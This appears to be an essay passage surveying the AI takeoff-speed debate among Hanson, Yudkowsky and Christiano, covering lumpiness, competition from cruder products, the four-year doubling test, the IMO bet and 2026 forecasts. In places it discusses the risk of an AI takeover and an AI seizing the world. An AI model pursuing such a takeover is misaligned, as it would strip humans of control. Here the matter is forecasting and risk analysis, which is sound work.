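Yudkowsky thought the comparison with farming and industry was fundamentally mistaken. He held that people can only reason loosely about causes when they face something new. They can't calculate the outcome, as engineers can calculate a moon rocket's path before its first launch. Nor can they rely on the record of similar cases, which for an ordinary project is usually a better guide than the planners' own reasoning. For example, he argued that people could not use Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, to predict the pace of progress once much faster minds took over the design work.

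Hanson answered that no feature is "deep" or "surface" in itself, because which features matter depends on the decision being made. Someone deciding whether to hold up a hammer in a thunderstorm should consider its length and whether it conducts electricity, while someone packing it in a toolbox should consider its weight and volume. For AI, he wanted the concepts that economists use for systems whose growth depends on accumulated knowledge. Yudkowsky replied that to put brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI under one word was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there".

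As Yudkowsky pointed out, Hanson had chosen the past transitions for their effect on growth, so their similar effects are poor evidence that they had similar causes. But rejecting all comparison with the past would leave little to rely on except Yudkowsky's own theory, which nobody had tested.

The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2013) relied on observation even more than Hanson did. He agreed that any superintelligence would arrive gradually and in many places, but was surprised that Hanson found the idea plausible at all, since clever people who spend their lives studying intelligence don't seem to get any cleverer. One reader pointed out that those people cannot rewrite their own brains. Caplan's rule of believing it when he sees it would also count against Hanson's forecast, because nobody has seen an economy double in a month.

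### Lumpiness and AlphaGo Zero

From 2014 Hanson increasingly described the dispute as being about *lumpiness*, meaning how much progress comes in a few large steps instead of many small ones. In "I Still Don't Get Foom", a response that year to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, he asked how one small project could become better at software innovation than the rest of the world combined. In 2018 he proposed using citations to measure lumpiness. A few papers in every field get far more citations than the rest, but the pattern is much the same from field to field, so he saw no sign that AI research was unusually lumpy. Citations are useful evidence about research papers but weaker evidence about AI systems, because several modest papers may combine into one very capable machine.

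DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, in October 2017, between those two posts. It started with only the rules, played against itself, and within days surpassed the version that had beaten one of the world's best players. Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about it that month, in posts that LessWrong lists under *AI Takeoff*. Yudkowsky counted it in favour of his side because the program played better without centuries of human knowledge about Go. Hanson answered that computer science had long produced simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting lines to data. He expected human-level AI to need many more of them.

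Go could not settle the matter, because it has exact rules and a computer can play itself millions of times. Language was a fairer test. A reader commenting on the Cyc post at Overcoming Bias quoted Hanson as expecting AIs that could use Cyc "well before" AIs that could use ordinary human writing. Another reader asked, with some disbelief, whether anyone imagined an AI skipping the curated databases and going straight to Wikipedia, Google Books and the open web. Companies later built language models in much that way, while Cyc never became the foundation its makers had intended.

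The computer scientist Richard Sutton called this pattern the "bitter lesson". *Learning the Bitter Lesson at EconLog* (2026), from Economist Writing Every Day, summarises it as researchers repeatedly relying on specialised human expertise and being outperformed by methods that improve with more computing power. The lesson also weakens the comparison with cities, because training adjusts billions of interdependent parts of a neural network together, and nobody has to understand how they fit. By late 2026 this one broad method had produced systems that write, program and prove theorems, which is hard to reconcile with Hanson's reply about AlphaGo Zero.

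Hanson was right that a capable AI needs to know a great deal. Language models learn from text that millions of people wrote, so their ability rests on a huge number of small contributions. He was wrong about how AI would acquire that knowledge, and this matters for locality. Entering facts by hand would have required a large organisation or a shared project, but a single company can train its model on most of the public web. Hanson still holds the wider position, and in July 2024 he debated the danger from AI with the podcaster Liron Shapira.

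### The gap between leading developers

His forecast about leads has held up better. OpenAI's early lead over Anthropic did not last, by nostalgebraist's account. The best models with downloadable weights, which anyone can run and modify, were some months behind the leaders in late 2026. Going by Hanson's list, rivals should stay this close in an industry with similar designs and many leaks.

But very few firms lead the field, which fits Hanson's picture less well. *Where I stand on RSI* (Lambert, September 2026) describes a few organisations, particularly OpenAI and Anthropic, as using thousands of AI agents at once to improve their own work. Each agent's contribution may be as small as Hanson expected, but some of the contributors are now copies of one model inside one company, so the number of contributions is no longer a good guide to how many firms will share the gains. Hanson's list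 does allow for a few firms pulling ahead, since it includes differences in resources and the advantage that earlier wins give in later rounds.

These companies still differ from UberTool because they sell their tools to the public, including to people who build competing products, and buy chips and electricity from others. But outsiders can compare only the models that companies release, so the gap between the best systems inside OpenAI and Anthropic may be larger or smaller than it looks. If either company stopped selling its strongest models and used them only for its own research, it would be following UberTool's plan quite closely, and its rivals would have fewer chances to learn from its work.

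## How Christiano's competition argument reworked Hanson's position

Hanson expected UberTool's secretive plan to fail because most improvements come from outsiders. Paul Christiano instead doubted the plan because a rival would start selling a cruder version of the same product first. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) used this reasoning to predict that weaker AI would transform the economy before anyone built an AI far beyond human ability.

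### Why cruder versions come first

A slightly worse version of a machine is usually easier to build than the machine itself, so someone will probably work out how to build the worse version first. If it is worth nearly as much, many firms gain by building it right away. By the time anyone finishes the better machine, worse versions are already in use.

Suppose a full system becomes possible in year five and would earn its owner 100 that year, while a cruder version would earn 50 in year four. One firm waits for the full system. Its rival sells the cruder version in year four, spends the 50 on engineers and chips, and learns from its customers. The rival is more likely to finish the full system first, and even if both finish on the same day, the firm that waited has to win customers from its rival. The rival faces the same threat from anyone who can sell a version worth 25 in year three.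 Competition moves the first sale earlier, until the product barely pays, and buyers see its value climb from 25 to 50 to 100.

Christiano applied the same reasoning to military power and training costs. He argued that if a developer could raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, someone else could probably have raised half as much six months earlier. That would have been enough to train an AI that merely transformed the world and earned its developer "6 months of absurd profits".

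All this depends on value rising smoothly with quality. Suppose the year-four version has nearly all the parts of the full system but is useless until the last one is added. Nobody can sell it, so the value goes from 0 to 100 in year five, however many firms are competing. Christiano's argument also depends on investors recognising a promising design and the law allowing customers to use it.

### The four-year doubling

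Christiano turned the argument into a forecast that world output would double over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubled. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with 3 or 4 percent in recent decades. He described a fast takeoff as one in which growth goes from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent without a period of growth at around 30 percent.

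A takeoff can pass this test and still be explosive. Christiano expected hyperbolic growth, in which output is proportional to 1/(T − t) and T is the date at which the formula diverges. On that curve, output doubles whenever the time left until T halves. The four-year doubling runs from eight years before T to four years before, the two-year doubling from four to two, and the one-year doubling from two to one. This is the same curve as r = 2 in the toy equation for Yudkowsky's argument. Christiano could therefore believe in an intelligence explosion and still call the takeoff slow. He warned that governments would have only a few years to react.

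Christiano was not certain that takeoff would be gradual. In the discussions of late 2021, he gave about a 30 percent chance that the one-year doubling would come without a four-year doubling before it, and a 10 to 20 percent chance of something like the more extreme world Yudkowsky expected.

### What Christiano kept and what he dropped

| | Hanson | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Who gets the gains | How abruptly powerful AI arrives |
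| Why a lone project loses | Most improvements come from elsewhere, and its own leak | Rivals profit from cruder versions first |
| Likely first machine minds | Brain emulations | AI systems that companies train and sell |
| Source of ability | Mostly accumulated content | No special role for content |
| Self-improvement | Bursts that usually run out | Real, and gradually stronger |
| Warning before very fast growth | Little | At least one four-year doubling |

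Christiano kept Hanson's reasoning from economic growth, his picture of many competing firms, and his distrust of stories in which one insight changes everything. He also treated the danger of an AI takeover as a central problem, even in a slow takeoff. Wells (2026) reported in *Driverless* that Christiano opened a lecture series in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years".

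Hanson may have been forecasting a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, though Christiano named him as a central example of someone who expected a slow one. Christiano counted a takeoff as slow if world output completed a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling. Hanson expected growth to speed up at least sixtyfold within a few years. If the growth rate rose sixtyfold at a steady percentage pace, the rise would have to take a little over six years to meet that condition. A rise lasting three or four years would be too fast.

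It is hard to say how much Christiano took from Hanson. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the 2018 essay as revisiting some of Hanson's old arguments and adding new ones. In the discussion under his essay, Christiano wrote that Hanson's more detailed claims, such as minds being messy and having many parts, were irrelevant to the conclusion and distracted from the strongest part of the case. He also disagreed with many of them. His comment is good evidence that he left those claims out deliberately, but not that he got the competition argument from Hanson. He could easily have reached that argument on his own, since the idea that firms rush to sell whatever is already profitable is ordinary economics.

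### Chimpanzees and mediocre self-improvers

Christiano had to explain why humans had pulled so far ahead of chimpanzees with so little change to the brain. He answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for skill with technology. Selection can steadily improve the traits it favors while other abilities change abruptly. AI developers do select for usefulness, so he expected AI's usefulness to rise more evenly.

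A reader asked about the gap between the mathematician John von Neumann and an ordinary person with a brain of about the same size. Christiano thought his answer still applied, though less well, since evolution came closer to selecting people for technical talent. He compared the gap with successive 50 percent gains in the land speed record. Those gains had come much closer together than he expected, and he admitted that the analogy seemed to undermine his point.

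Yudkowsky replied in September 2021 that evolution had not selected humans for nuclear engineering either. It selected them for chipping hand axes and outwitting one another, and the resulting brain could also build reactors. He concluded that some small changes to a mind must add many abilities at once, and that AI developers might find one. I think Christiano's answer does not refute this argument. Selecting for usefulness makes developers more likely to find partial versions of such a change along the way, but it does not show that useful partial versions exist.

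Christiano argued that an AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before one that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that the mediocre one might come only a month, or an hour, earlier. He returned to the analogy of the nuclear reactor, where a small increase in the multiplication factor, from 0.999 to 1.001, turns a reaction that dies out into one that grows.

Christiano replied that AI would at some point double the pace of the whole field of AI research. The next doubling might take another six months, the one after that three months, and so on. He argued that if a system could foom in a day, then years earlier there would have been one that could foom in a month, and it would have done so first. This is a good reply if the self-improvement loop speeds up gradually, but it doesn't help much if the loop can't sustain itself until one missing part is added, which is what Yudkowsky had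 in mind.

### Thresholds, neglected ideas and regulators

Yudkowsky made the same complaint about value, arguing that someone looking back can always find a precursor, but that it may have had almost none of the later invention's effect. He pointed out that nobody built a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions, and that the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew at a fifth of the speed.

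Christiano accepted that individual projects often improve suddenly when someone adds a missing trick. He thought the best system in a crowded field seldom does, because the leaders have already found the easy gains. People usually build the first version of a technology somewhat before it matters and then improve it. He had earlier told a commenter that even one case of a new algorithm suddenly making an economically important problem a hundred times easier would make him more sympathetic to fast takeoff.

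Yudkowsky also doubted that investors would notice the right path in time. The Wright brothers' aeroplane received a tiny share of the money the world spent on vehicles. Likewise, he argued, the world could spend a trillion dollars on AI research and still neglect the prototype that turns out to be important. He pointed to AlphaGo, which DeepMind built when no comparable team was attempting the same thing. Christiano replied that AlphaGo showed what happens when a large laboratory enters a field of lone programmers. He expected no such opening in an industry that had already spent trillions, but said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if total spending on AI research jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year.

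They disagreed as sharply about regulation. Yudkowsky thought the economy had become bad at using cleverness. Researchers could already design a vaccine in a day but needed far longer to get permission to sell it, and an AI that could build houses would still need planning approval. He expected output to stay on trend until an AI was powerful enough to ignore the rules. Christiano listed goods that firms could make more of, including factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and power lines. He said some countries might refuse, but probably not all of them would.

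By the end, Christiano saw why he and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything to bet on. Yudkowsky thought a company might come out of nowhere with an AI that could end the world, but he did not expect this to happen with an AI that earned a lot of money.

### How often technology jumps

The research group AI Impacts tried to answer the question with historical evidence. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* counts an advance as a discontinuity if it lifts some measure of progress well above its past trend, and gives the size of the jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a vehicle's top speed had been rising by 2 kilometres an hour each year and a new engine added 60 at once, that would be a thirty-year discontinuity. The group considered large jumps extremely rare in technology generally and found no convincing argument that AI would be an exception,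 though it called the question open.

On the day Christiano's essay appeared, Grace (2018) published *Will AI see sudden progress?*, which collected the arguments for a jump. She thought a small group or an AI could take over the world without a sudden jump in anything, but that a takeover was less likely without one.

The low base rate is a fair place to start, and it shifts the burden of proof onto people who predict a jump, but the rate depends a good deal on the measure. In the 2021 discussions, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that nobody had been able to predict what GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would be able to do from its text-prediction score. Christiano answered that researchers also extrapolate performance on particular tasks, and that many of those trends were smooth too. He asked Yudkowsky to name any other measure he preferred, and Yudkowsky said the milestones he cared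 about were hard to define in advance.

### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one disagreement they could settle, on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. Christiano set out the terms in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He put the chance that an AI would win gold between 2022 and 2025 below 8 percent, and Yudkowsky put it above 16 percent. The AI had to exist before that year's contest and work under its time limits. Christiano also put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem, usually problem six, below 4 percent.

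Yudkowsky and Christiano bet credibility rather than money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn one bit of credit, because he had given that outcome twice the probability that Christiano had. If no AI won gold, Christiano would earn about an eighth of a bit.

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad in two 4.5-hour sessions, without tools or the internet (*OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reproduces the announcement). Google also announced a gold, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost the bet.

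Christiano had written beforehand that an IMO gold medal might raise his chance of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent, but that he would raise it less if the AI could not solve the hardest problems, which is what happened. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), both models solved the same five of the six problems, none of them harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth was far beyond anything a system had managed. Christiano had also pointed out that little money had gone into theorem proving, so a surprise there would be little evidence about crowded fields. Yudkowsky deserves credit for being less surprised by fast progress in mathematics, but the result is weak evidence for a foom.

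### The forecast in 2026

Christiano was right about the order in which products appeared. In 2021 he told Yudkowsky to expect "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", which would greatly speed up programming before anything more dramatic happened. Companies did sell weak chatbots and coding tools to the public for years before selling better ones. No developer went straight from a private prototype to a system that could do most programming.

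The economic half of the forecast has gone much worse. In *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, Messer (2026) wrote in October that the AI boom did not show up in the productivity data, and argued that it will not until companies stop using AI to cut costs and start building new things with it.

The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way but call economic growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years. They consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline, about a quarter of the rate required for a four-year doubling. Their view is close to what Yudkowsky said in 2021, though their reasons are less alarming.

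Christiano's timelines for AI have meanwhile become very short. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three if developers do not slow down, and he told Patel that the risk of an AI takeover in that year was nearer 10 percent than 1 percent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as seeing "very little chance" of a transition that looks smooth. He said this while explaining that developers would probably have to slow the process down somehow, so he was not giving up the idea that abilities improve gradually.

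The one-in-three scenario is still hard to fit to the four-year test. Suppose superintelligence arrives in November 2027 and world output immediately starts doubling every year. To meet the test, output would have to have doubled between late 2023 and late 2027, but at 3 percent a year it grows by about 13 percent in four years.

Christiano had anticipated this possibility in 2021, when Yudkowsky asked him whether his prediction would change if everything went wild in 2025 rather than 2055. He answered that some of the prediction's important assumptions would then have failed and that he wouldn't have much confidence in it. In 2023 he proposed a test based on the yearly revenue of general AI systems. In a gradual takeoff, revenue should reach tens of trillions of dollars before growth explodes, whereas a fast takeoff could start at any level. He assumed that, on the fast view, the explosion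 was equally likely to come in each of the six tenfold steps from $10 million to $10 trillion. Reaching $1 billion without an explosion ruled out two of the six steps, which moved the odds towards a slow takeoff by a factor of 3/2. Reaching $100 billion without one would make the factor three.

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes objected that believing in fast takeoff does not commit anyone to a forecast of chatbot revenue, just as believing in the conservation of energy does not tell anyone the half-life of tritium. Christiano replied that a fast takeoff does require weaker AI to fall short of transforming the world first. He allowed that this could realistically happen in one way, if powerful AI came so soon that the economic impact of weaker AI had no time to grow. His forecast for 2027 is close to that case.

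His old sketch of self-improvement fits 2026 better than his growth test does. If AI research doubles its pace, then doubles it again after six months, again after three, and so on, the whole series takes only a year. The comparison is inexact because the sketch was about the entire field, while METR estimated a doubling at Anthropic alone. Still, the sketch shows how someone who expects gradual improvement can also expect superintelligence within months. One chapter of Patel's interview with Christiano is about why revenue growth is slowing if AI progress has doubled.

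A likely reason for the gap is that AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* builds this into its forecasts, in which, by the time AI could readily do 20 percent of the economy's cognitive tasks, it would be doing a larger share of AI research. The framework gives about a 25 percent chance that AI would go from that point to being able to do all cognitive tasks in under a year. Even if competition put every cruder model on sale, as Christiano said it would, hospitals, builders and governments could still have too little time to reorganise around any of them.

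The four-year doubling could even come after superintelligence, if factories and power stations take years to build no matter who designs them. Christiano's prediction would then be technically correct. But he cared about the test because he expected weaker AI to transform the world before people faced powerful AI, and a doubling that came after superintelligence would give them no warning.
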